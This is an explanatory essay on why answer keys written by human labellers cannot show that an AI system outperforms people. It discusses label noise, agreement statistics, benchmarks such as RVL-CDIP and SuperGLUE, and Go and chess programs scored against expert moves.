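# Why human-supplied ground truth cannot certify superhuman performance

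## What does it mean to grade an AI against answers supplied by people?

Developers usually measure an AI system by giving it a set of questions and counting how many of its answers match a list of correct ones. For many tasks, such as reading X-rays or classifying text, people make that list by looking at each item and writing down an answer. Researchers call this answer key ground truth or reference labels, and they call the people who write it annotators or labellers. The method is sound as long as the labellers know more than the system, but it becomes unreliable when that is in doubt.

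In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the policy researcher David Manheim uses chess to illustrate the problem. He imagines trying to measure the progress of chess programs in 1970, when Mac Hack VI plays decently and wins some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster. We could ask grandmasters to grade moves, then check whether each program finds the move they think best, or at least avoids blunders.

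For decades, grading chess programs by how often they chose the same moves as grandmasters would have worked. A weak program loses mostly through mistakes that any grandmaster can see, so a program that matches grandmasters more often is nearly always stronger. Manheim argues that the method would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play are not always the moves that win. Suppose grandmasters choose a move that leads to a draw and overlook one that wins. A program that finds the winning move gets no credit, while a weaker program that repeats the grandmasters' choice gets full credit. Once programs are better than their graders, positions like this account for much of the difference in programs' scores, and the better program may well rank lower.

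Chess programs can be tested without human graders because they can play each other. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a set of 100 positions for testing AI models, does without them too, by taking its answers from the chess engine Stockfish. Manheim worries about the many fields where the best people fall well short of perfection and neither method is available.

### How people make an answer key

The simplest answer key records one person's answer to each question. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to checking the records that AI systems leave of their work, accepts a single careful labeller for objective features. For subjective features, such as tone or harmfulness, it calls for several labellers, because people often disagree and have biases.

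When several people label the same item, someone has to combine their answers into one, and the easiest way is a majority vote. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. They report that, in the field's slang, a majority answer is a "silver label", while "gold labels" are answers, often from experts, that a team has decided to treat as the truth. Both are substitutes for the truth. If the truth were available for every item, Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody would need to label anything. Several interviewees thought some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but still had to produce one gold label for each, because the next step of the project required it.

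The more careful alternative is adjudication, a further review of the items on which labellers disagree. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people independently judged each of 120 recorded AI agent runs on three yes-or-no points and differed on at least one point in 62 of them. An adjudication meeting then settled every difference, with a written justification for each decision. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a senior expert decides disputed items, with a majority vote as the last resort.

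Adjudicators do not necessarily follow a fixed rule. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), one radiologist and two trainees graded 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a five-step scale. If all three grades were clearly healthy or all three were clearly diseased, that answer stood. The other X-rays went to a discussion, after which two X-rays with the same three initial grades could receive different final grades.

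The same study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of answer key. Fifty-one high-school students judged the X-rays with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect AI. The advice raised their score from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain, when their answers were graded against the labels in the public database that the images came from. When the same answers were graded against the radiologists' key, which set aside 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate, the score rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer significant. Part of the loss of significance may come from having fewer images, and Baltay and colleagues do not claim that their panel was right and the database wrong. The panel graded somewhat more severely overall, which could explain the difference without any error in the database.

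### Accuracy and agreement

An AI system's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the answer key. Its accuracy is the share on which its answer is true, whether or not anyone knows the true answer. Only a key without mistakes guarantees that the two are equal. If the key contains mistakes, a system that gives only true answers scores below 100%, and the more mistakes there are, the lower it scores.

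Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, call the true answer the oracle label and observe that many benchmarks have confounded accuracy with agreement. Part of the reason is that agreement is much easier to measure. A researcher can compare the system's answers with each labeller's, and the labellers' answers with one another, but cannot see the true answers, and so cannot see how accurate the system or the labellers are.

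Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong, but it is tempting to treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. Harvey and colleagues found that most of the people they interviewed who managed labelling projects aimed for high agreement. Some acknowledged that agreement does not imply correctness but felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

Raw agreement can also mislead because two sources will often match by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each source uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

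Correcting for chance agreement can turn a respectable score into a failure. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a company's report on its own product, Dooskin (2026) tested an AI that predicts which of two versions of a web page will do better with real visitors. On the 33 tests where the AI was most confident, the new version had won 31 times. The AI was right on 25, or 75.8%. Chance agreement was 78.0%, so kappa was −0.10. Always picking the new version would have scored 93.9%.

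Dooskin also put 50 such tests to fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of running them. Each website had shown both versions to visitors and recorded which one won, so the true answers were known. The practitioners agreed with one another quite well, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs, but they were right only 48.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, so an answer key based on it would have looked reliable because of their agreement but been wrong on 26 entries. With so few tests, the study might have missed some modest skill, but the gap between the practitioners' agreement and their accuracy is hard to explain away.

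The problem there was that the practitioners made the same mistakes on the same items. Voting tends to cancel out independent errors, which coincide no more often than chance, but it does not remove shared ones.

### Better than which people?

Manheim uses "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans. Others apply the word to less capable systems, and *superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the meanings can differ. Its example is CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, which did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. That made it better than nearly everyone alive, but not better than the best radiologist tested.

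The claims that matter most for answer keys are that a system beats the average labeller, the best labeller, or a majority vote of the panel. If three labellers are right on 75%, 80% and 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions, the average labeller, whom Xu and colleagues define as one picked at random from the pool, is right 80% of the time. A system with an accuracy of 83% beats the average labeller but loses to the best one. At 87% it beats each of them but may still lose to their majority vote, which would be right on almost 90% of the questions if their errors were independent. If they mostly share their errors, the vote adds little and could even do worse than the best labeller.

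Published comparisons have often left the choice unclear. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the source of the human scores on popular tests of language understanding. In SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests, one human score averages individual labellers, while several others come from a majority vote of five. For the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, researchers graded one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, a method that Declerck and colleagues think probably underrates people. By contrast, the machines that became famous for chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* played against champions.

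Papers still define the human bar differently. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, has at least two human experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its bar. Beating that bar is a little harder than beating the best single expert, since a different person may supply the best attempt each time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system could comfortably outperform that sample on a task and still fall short of the best expert attempt.

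### What it takes to certify superiority

Evidence can certify that a system is better than a group of people only if it would have come out differently had the system not been better. A long chess match meets this condition, because a program no stronger than its opponent would be expected to score no more than about half the points. Grading a program on how often it matches grandmasters' moves fails the condition, because a program that copied them perfectly would score 100% and a stronger program would score less. No score on this test can therefore show that a program is better than the grandmasters.

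Human-supplied answers may still support a weaker claim. Xu and colleagues use "certify" to mean showing, with a stated level of confidence, that a system beats the average labeller. They derive that confidence from agreement figures and assumptions about how people's and machines' errors coincide. They advise checking these assumptions against a small set of true answers where possible.

Low scores can be as hard to interpret as high ones. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had people and the AI model GPT-5 look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They first scored GPT-5 against an answer key made from the passages that all the human readers agreed on, and only 2% of its flags were correct. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed passages, and 90% of GPT-5's flags were correct under the revised key. The figure was also 90% when fact-checkers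 did the review instead. Individual readers had caught only about a fifth of the errors in these revised keys.

The 2% would have been much the same whether GPT-5 was raising false alarms or finding errors that the readers had missed, so people could not use it to tell which was happening. The 90% also calls for some caution, because GPT-5's own alarms helped decide which passages the reviewers saw, and the reviewers read its comments before making their final decisions. Fresh runs of the model, whose alarms nobody had reviewed, scored lower.

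### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

So far, "the true answer" has meant something that people can get wrong. That is right for many questions, such as whether a patient has a lung tumour, where the answer doesn't depend on what radiologists think. But whether a text reads as angry depends on how readers react to it, and there is no fact beyond their reactions for them to get wrong.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in statistical terms. For tasks like recognising objects or handwritten digits, it may be reasonable to give each item one true answer and treat departures from it as error. For tasks like judging sentiment or toxicity, the paper allows each labeller a different true answer, which combines a shared reading of the item with that person's stable deviation from it. A reader who consistently finds sarcasm offensive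 may not be wrong, unlike a radiologist who consistently sees tumours that are not there.

Low agreement is common on judgment questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion. But low agreement alone does not show which kind of question people are answering. The three readers of the knee X-rays reached only 0.18 on the full scale, by a version of kappa for more than two labellers, although the wear in a knee is a physical fact, even if the boundaries between grades are partly convention. Chew and colleagues suggest looking at where the disagreement falls. If it is concentrated on certain items, whoever labels them, there is probably one truth that is sometimes hard to see. If it is concentrated among certain people or pairs of people, they may be applying different standards.

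"Superhuman" has a narrower meaning for judgment questions. If the right answer is whatever most readers would say, a system can predict that answer better than any single reader, but it cannot be more right than the readers as a whole. Human labels are then the proper way to measure performance, and the main worry is whether the labellers resemble the readers whose reactions matter.

Test designers can also change the kind of question they ask. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which surveys what people believe, from prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one belief written into the instructions. A labeller can misapply a written rule, so a prescriptive answer key can contain a kind of mistake that a survey of beliefs cannot. Labellers can also disagree about how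 a rule applies. The two labellers in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* worked from the same policy document and still found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had complied with it. Manheim's difficulty therefore arises for questions of fact, and for questions of judgment once there is a rule that people can misapply.

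## How high can a system score when the answer key contains human mistakes?

Suppose a test offers two possible answers to each question, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and one labeller has written the answer key. Call the system's accuracy *m* and the labeller's accuracy *h*. The system matches the key when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability *mh* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*). The system's score is therefore

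agreement = *mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*).

If the labeller is right 90% of the time, a second, equally accurate labeller will match the key on 81% + 1% = 82% of the questions. A system that is 95% accurate will match it on 86%, and a system that never makes a mistake will match it on 90%. This score ceiling equals the accuracy of the key because a perfect system loses points only where the labeller was wrong.

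Errors in the answer key also shrink the differences between systems' scores. By the formula, each extra point of accuracy adds 2*h* − 1 points to the score, which is 0.8 of a point when the labeller is right 90% of the time. Two systems with accuracies of 90% and 95% would then score four points apart instead of five. With a labeller who is right only 70% of the time, they would be two points apart, and with one who tosses a coin, every system would have an expected score of 50%. As long as the labeller does better than chance, the more accurate system still has the higher expected score, but detecting the difference takes a longer test. If both systems answer the same questions, the test needs about 1.6 times as many questions with the 90% key as with an error-free one, and more than six times as many with the 70% key.

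Mistakes in the answer key can also hide part of a system's improvement when the answers are numbers. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of data that programs extract from scientific papers, compares a model trained on raw records with one trained on cleaned records. Cleaning cut the model's average error by 22%. When 15% of the records were wrong and the test used uncleaned records too, the measured improvement was 16%.

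Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a more general version of the ceiling, for any number of possible answers. They assume that a labeller's chance of error depends only on the true answer, and that the labeller gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. Under these assumptions, the highest expected score is one minus the key's error rate, and only a perfect system reaches it. They conclude that developers can safely use a faulty key to choose between models.

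An answer key with mistakes can rank two imperfect systems in the wrong order if labellers find some answers harder than others. Suppose half of a set of scans show disease, and the labeller is right on 95% of the healthy scans but only 70% of the diseased ones. A system that is right on 90% of the healthy scans and 98% of the diseased ones has a true accuracy of 94% but scores 77.6% against the labeller's key. Another that is right on 97% and 88% has a true accuracy of 92.5% but scores 78.8%. The more accurate system scores lower because its advantage is on the diseased scans, where the labeller's mistakes cause more correct answers to be marked wrong.

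### When a system shares the key's mistakes

Real errors are often more complicated than this, because whatever misleads a labeller about an item may also mislead a system. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the items. System A usually answers those items correctly, while system B usually makes the same mistake as the labellers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the items where the key is right | 98% | 95% |
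| Right on the items where the key is wrong | 90% | 10% |
| True accuracy | 97.2% | 86.5% |
| Score against the key | 89.2% | 94.5% |

On items where the key is wrong, a system earns a point only by giving the same wrong answer. System A earns a point on one in ten of these items and system B on nine in ten, so B scores higher overall despite doing worse on the rest. A longer test would only measure this incorrect ranking more precisely.

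System B also scores above 90%, the most a perfect system could get. This ceiling applies only to systems that give true answers, so a system that copies the key's mistakes can exceed it. If an audit has established how often a key is wrong, a score above the ceiling is therefore evidence that the system has learned some of the errors.

Systems seem to have reproduced human mistakes in RVL-CDIP, the usual test for programs that sort documents by type. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best published score is 98.8%, which means the system disagreed with the answer key on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, that system must have reproduced nearly nine in ten of the wrong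 labels.

A model can match the answer key's mistakes on pages it has never seen because the mistakes follow patterns. Lawyers' identification codes appear on 92% of the documents, and Larson and Leach found that models trained on the original labels use the codes mostly on pages whose label is wrong. Donut, a publicly available model, scored 95.2% on the original test, 84.2% with the codes erased, and 78.9% on 1,002 pages from other sources. SigLIP 2, a general image model not trained on the collection, scored little more than 50% on the original test but 93.1% on the outside pages. Label errors explain only part of that reversal. The outside pages are also more modern, and some of the original category names describe their contents poorly, which lowers the score of a model that relies on the names alone.

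### What a vote can repair

If the trouble is independent errors, more labellers will fix it. Let five people, each right 90% of the time, label every item, and take the majority answer. The vote is right when at least three of them are:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991.

The ceiling rises from 90% to 99.1%. Even three labellers would raise it to 97.2%.

Now suppose the five people all mislabel the same 5% of the items, and each independently mislabels another 5%. Each is still right 90% of the time, but their vote is right on only 94.9% of the items. Adding more labellers who get the same 5% wrong could not raise that above 95%.

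Shared mistakes also raise the labellers' agreement without making them more accurate. Two of these labellers agree on 82% of the items if their errors are independent and on 90.5% if they share half their errors.

### Is agreement between labellers a ceiling?

Many researchers have taken the labellers' agreement, 82% in the first example, as the highest score a system could get. They reason that a computer can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers on language processing that state this belief outright. None gave a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find one.

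A search for counterexamples found six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the agreement between labellers, on tasks such as picking out medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in court testimony. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Because the search targeted such cases, it does not show how common they are, but if agreement were a true upper bound, there should be none. The comparison is a little rough, because papers often report agreement as kappa and system performance as F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of positive items it finds. The two measures coincide only when chance agreement is close to zero.

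In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) set out to show that agreement between labellers limits a model's performance, and their results are the best evidence that it does. They had 83 native speakers label 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and trained models on steadily larger portions of the data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Polish model reached 0.536 after 150,000 tweets and then stopped improving, just short of the labellers' agreement of 0.571. They inferred that labelling more Polish tweets would waste money unless the topics changed.

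Their own data contain exceptions to this rule, though it may well have been good advice. When they measured by F1 instead, the Polish and Slovenian models both scored above the labellers' agreement. The Bulgarian model did so on the original scale, 0.378 to 0.367, but they considered agreement that low a poor guide to the task's difficulty.

The formula for independent errors explains both sets of results. A system exactly as accurate as the labellers will match one of them as often as they match each other, and a more accurate system will score higher. Models approaching human accuracy may seem to be nearing a limit because their scores approach the labellers' agreement rate. When labellers share errors, the agreement rate does not even show when a system has reached human accuracy. In the example where half the mistakes are shared, the labellers agree on 90.5% of the items, while a perfect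 system scores 90% against any one of them.

Low agreement between annotators usually goes with low system scores. Boguslav and Cohen found a clear positive correlation between the two, even among the 20 systems that scored above the agreement level. *SemClinBr*, a paper on a collection of labelled Portuguese clinical notes, quotes Roberts and colleagues' more modest view that agreement is "an indication of how hard a recognition task is".

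### How a model can outdo its teachers

It may still seem odd that a model could outperform the people whose labels it learned from. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early study of programs that find noun phrases, trained a separate model on each of several people's labels. Each model performed about as well as the person who had labeled its data, and the study treats that person's performance as an effective upper bound.

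Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to show why agreement between annotators need not limit a model's score. Each item was a single number, and two simulated labellers each marked it positive or negative at random, with a higher chance of "positive" for higher numbers. The model trained on 1,000 items, half labelled by each labeller, and then all three labelled 100 new ones. Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 against the labellers averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 for the labellers against each other.

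The model can agree with a labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other because its answers don't vary at random as theirs do. If each labeller independently calls an item positive 70% of the time, two labellers agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. The model has learned from many similar items that "positive" is the likelier answer and always gives it, so it agrees with either labeller 70% of the time. In effect, it takes a majority vote across similar items, even though each item in its training data had only one label.

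A model needs enough data to become more accurate than its labels, as a small example from Chen and colleagues shows. The example has eight kinds of item and labels that are wrong 25% of the time. With eight training examples, a model can fit every label, including the mistakes, and is then right on 75% of new items. With 32 examples, items of the same kind have conflicting labels, so the model has to learn the more common one. It then matches only 75% of its training labels but is right on every kind of item.

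Richie and colleagues then gave the labellers different thresholds for "positive", made them more or less consistent, hid from the model one of the two numbers the labellers were using, and added noise to the model's answers. In 46 of the 54 combinations of these conditions, the model still agreed with the labellers more than they agreed with each other. Different thresholds helped, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each labeller than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where the model fell short, it lacked information that the labellers had, and in seven of those its answers were also noisy.

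The only true answers in the simulation are the labellers' own tendencies. It therefore shows that a model can predict labellers better than they predict each other, but this makes the model more accurate only if their usual answer is correct. If they usually get a certain kind of item wrong, the model will learn to get it wrong every time.

Larson and Leach trained one model on the 320,000 original training labels of the RVL-CDIP dataset, and it recognised at most 31% of the handwritten pages in a set from outside the dataset. The same model recognised 93% when trained on corrected labels. There was plenty of training data, but the errors in the original labels were too consistent to average out.

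### Can a higher score mean a worse system?

*Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (Kofler, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "peak ground truth" for the point beyond which matching the key more closely makes a system's real performance worse. Up to that point, real performance improves as the system's answers become more similar to the key. Beyond it, they can become more similar only by reproducing the key's mistakes, and a score of 100% would mean that the system had reproduced all of them. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, because these mistakes are in test items that the system has not trained on.

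Some examples come from biomedical images, where labellers trace the outlines of cells or tumours. In one kind of microscopy, a neuron looks larger or smaller depending on the brightness threshold someone chooses, so a system that perfectly reproduces an expert's outline has partly reproduced that choice.

The curve is a theoretical sketch, and finding the real peak would require a measure of real performance, which is usually missing. Kofler and colleagues suggest estimating the peak from labeller agreement. They expect it to lie above the agreement between different labellers and below the agreement between one labeller's first and second attempts. They argue that a system that exceeds the second figure has begun to fit noise.

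This upper limit is doubtful. If a labeller is 90% accurate and the mistakes are random slips, the labeller repeats only 82% of their own answers, while a perfect system would match 90% of them. Richie and colleagues make the same point about their simulation. The two labellers in its basic version behave identically, so they could be one person labelling twice, and the model beat that person's self-agreement. If the mistakes are fixed habits, the labeller will repeat them almost every time and the estimate will be too high, as Kofler and colleagues acknowledge. The basic idea still holds, since system B in the table above is well past the peak, but agreement figures alone aren't enough to locate the peak.

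### Scoring by how far the experts agreed

In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) worry about a different mistake, concluding that a weak system is as good as an expert. If five doctors split three to two on an item, another doctor with the same training has about a 60% chance of siding with the majority, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. A test made up of such items barely distinguishes the two, and the doctor's chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100 is close to zero. If nine in ten doctors agree on each item, the doctor will almost certainly reach 80, and the person tossing a coin almost certainly won't.

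They recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%, a threshold they call a rule of thumb. As an example, they compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using an answer key supplied by five other radiologists. One task was to spot medical devices. On the 50 X-rays where the five had split three to two, the model Gemini 3 appeared slightly better than the three radiologists, with an F1 of 0.75 against their 0.72. On the 345 where the five were unanimous, the three radiologists reached 0.98 and Gemini 3 only 0.76.

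Some of their other comparisons are weaker. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored almost as well as the radiologists overall, 0.66 against 0.68, but far worse on the unanimous images, 0.35 against 0.70. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so a few different readings would change the scores considerably. A second dataset, of about 200,000 mammograms, had no separate doctor to compare with, so they drew the "human" answer at random from the labels used to make the answer key. Where those labels were unanimous, the human score had to be 100%.

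Elangovan and colleagues also reply to Richie and colleagues. They point out that on 100 items with 60% agreement, scores anywhere between 50% and 70% are likely by chance, so a model that outscores people may not be better. This is a fair warning about any single small test, but it does not explain the simulation, where the model's advantage persisted in the average of 100 repetitions.

Reporting scores by agreement level is a good way to expose a system that is worse than the experts, because its errors are hard to excuse on items where they all agree. It is much less useful for finding a system that is better. Elangovan and colleagues assume that the majority's answer is right, and on that assumption no system can be more accurate than a unanimous panel. If all five experts make the same mistake, the item goes into the group that is supposed to be most trustworthy, and a system that answers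 it correctly loses a point.

### When the human score is too low

So far the faulty key has mostly hidden superiority, but it can also create the appearance of superiority, depending on how researchers measure the human score. Suppose, as before, that labellers are right 90% of the time and make independent errors. Graded against one labeller's key, another labeller scores 82%, and a majority vote of five others scores 89%. A system with an accuracy of 95% scores 86%, which is higher than the single labeller's score but lower than the vote's.

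Declerck and colleagues found that comparisons between systems and people were often not rigorous in practice. In 2023, the best systems were ahead of the human score on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE. But the systems had answered every test question, while on most tasks people had answered only a small sample (3% for one set of yes-or-no questions). On a reading task where the systems did much better than people, the human workers had earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, which also needed only true-or-false judgments, people were wrong 18.2% of the time, and nobody had reported their pay. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some of the gap, but they had no experiment to test this.

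The keys also contained mistakes. In one, the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true", although the accompanying passage explains that it is acceptable. A careful reader would answer "false" and lose the point. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may have learned patterns that lead it to the key's answer. Its advantage over the reader would then be the same as system B's over system A.

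Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding at the time. They added that, without better tests, nobody could claim people were still ahead either. They wanted benchmark designers to train and pay human participants properly, describe those participants, and publish each person's answers so that others could recalculate the human score by a different method.

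Few designers have gone that far. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and just one of those stated how long people had to answer. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found samples of people that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and machines, and no estimate of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for the uncertainty in the human score and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

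## What did board games show about scoring moves against expert play?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Researchers can grade a Go program by showing it positions from professional games and counting how often it picks the professional's move. This match rate uses human moves as the answer key. Researchers can also let the program play and count its wins, which depend on the rules and not on anyone's opinion of its moves.

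*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) used both measures on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, the researchers trained a second neural network of the same design to predict the moves in amateur games from an online server. They then tested the networks on professional games.

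| | Human-trained network | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate with professionals | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Result in play | Lost to AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

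The network trained on human games matched professionals' moves most often, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. An answer key made from professionals' moves would therefore have ranked the weaker player first. This can happen whenever a system makes the same mistakes as the answer key.

The networks also estimated who would win each professional game from positions along the way. A network that was always certain and right would have an error of 0, and one that called every position even would have 0.25. AlphaGo Zero did better than the human-trained network here too, although it had never seen a professional game. One sentence in the paper says the human-trained network did better, but the paper's figures show the opposite. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Silver and colleagues gave little weight to predicting winners when they trained the network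 on human games.

A match rate can also stop rising while a program is still improving. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt DeepMind's method as a public program and tracked its progress. Its match rate with professionals levelled off near 46% about a twelfth of the way through training. But it only drew level with an earlier prototype roughly two-thirds of the way through, and by the end it was winning 60% of its games against that prototype.

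Wins are good evidence of greater strength only if there are enough of them. A player will win at least four games out of five against an equal opponent about 19% of the time, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee in 2016 was fairly weak evidence that it was stronger. The ELF OpenGo prototype played five games against each of four professionals ranked in the world's top 30 and won all 20. Against equal opponents, the chance of that is about one in a million. The professionals also had unlimited time, while the program had 50 seconds a move.

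### Move 37

The most famous disagreement between a Go program and expert opinion came in the second game of Lee's match. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond and lost the game. He said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

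An answer key based on professional play would almost certainly have marked move 37 wrong. AlphaGo's win does not prove that the move was right, because AlphaGo played more than a hundred moves in that game and could have won even if this one was a small mistake. The 1-in-10,000 estimate is not evidence of quality either, since most moves that people almost never play are bad. The better argument for the move is that a very strong player chose it, which makes it likely to be good, though strong players also make mistakes.

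Experts had trouble judging AlphaGo's moves partly because DeepMind had designed it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would give up points to make a win safer, which looks like an error to someone counting points.

To test a single move properly, a program plays many games from the same position, some with the disputed move and some with the alternative, and researchers compare the results. Backgammon players call this a rollout. After certain opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, experts usually left a single piece exposed on a valuable point, hoping to secure the point on the next turn. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that learned by playing itself, instead separated its two rearmost pieces. The program's move did better in rollouts, and tournament players changed their openings.

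Rollouts average out the luck of the dice, but they are not completely neutral. The same program usually plays both sides, and if it handles one kind of position badly, the move that leads there will look worse than it is.

### Match rates in chess

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured match rates on a much larger scale, using games from the online chess site Lichess. They sorted players into nine bands by rating, from 1100 to 1900, and took about 500,000 positions from each band. Versions of Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source program that learns from self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, matched it at most 46% of the time.

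They then used Leela's design to build Maia, a set of models trained to predict what people would play instead of what would win. Maia matched up to 52.9% of moves, a success because the goal was imitation. But the results would be absurd as a ranking of chess strength. Every Maia model matched the moves of players in these bands better than any version of Stockfish or Leela did. That includes the model trained on players rated around 1100, well below the site's average of 1525.

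Among weak programs, the match rate rose with strength. An early version of Leela that played almost at random reached only 26%, and later versions scored steadily higher. Among the Stockfish versions, the match rate did not consistently rise with strength. The three that looked furthest ahead had almost identical match rates, although they differed considerably in strength. A version that looked only one move ahead matched players rated around 1900 more often (39.1%) than one that looked five ahead (35.4%). This is roughly what one would expect from Manheim's thought experiment about grandmasters, although most of the players here were amateurs. Stockfish's match rate rose with the players' ratings, so it would probably match grandmasters somewhat more often.

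### Is every mismatch a mistake?

These figures may not reliably show how often experts err. Someone might argue that because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on about half of their moves, professionals must choose an inferior move at least half the time. They might add that experts in messier fields must do at least as badly, since Go's simple rules and quick, objective feedback should make it unusually easy to master.

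The first step requires that every position has a single best move and that the program always finds it. Suppose for now that the first requirement holds. Whenever the program and the professional disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 50%. If the program is wrong on 20% of moves, we can conclude only that the professional is wrong on at least 30%.

The program in this comparison is also weaker than assumed in the argument. The match rates describe the neural network's first choice, whereas the full AlphaGo Zero program searches through possible continuations before it moves. Silver and colleagues rated both on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The 40-day version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol, scored 3,739, well above the network whose first choice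 differed from the professionals' on half their moves.

The assumption of a single best move is the larger problem. As McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg point out, some chess positions have only one good move but others have many. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish that they tested chose the same move only 47% of the time. If there were always one best move, the two programs' error rates would have to total at least 53%. Some of their disagreements surely are errors, but many are more plausibly choices between moves of about equal value. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that Maia and Leela matched people more often when the best move was much better than the second best, so disagreements are more common where the choice matters less.

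The Go figures fit this explanation. Even the network trained to imitate human players differed from the professionals on 45.7% of moves, and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero differed on 48.7%. Superior play can hardly explain most of AlphaGo Zero's disagreement with professionals, because the weaker imitation network disagreed with them nearly as often.

Professionals certainly make serious mistakes, or they would not lose so consistently to programs. Counting those mistakes requires an estimate of how much each move hurt the player's chance of winning. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg estimate this for amateurs, calling a move a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points according to Stockfish. The method works only if Stockfish evaluates moves better than the players do, and the main evidence for that is its record of winning games. Without a similar estimate for professionals,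 the 50% figure is not an error rate and does not support claims about experts in other fields.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

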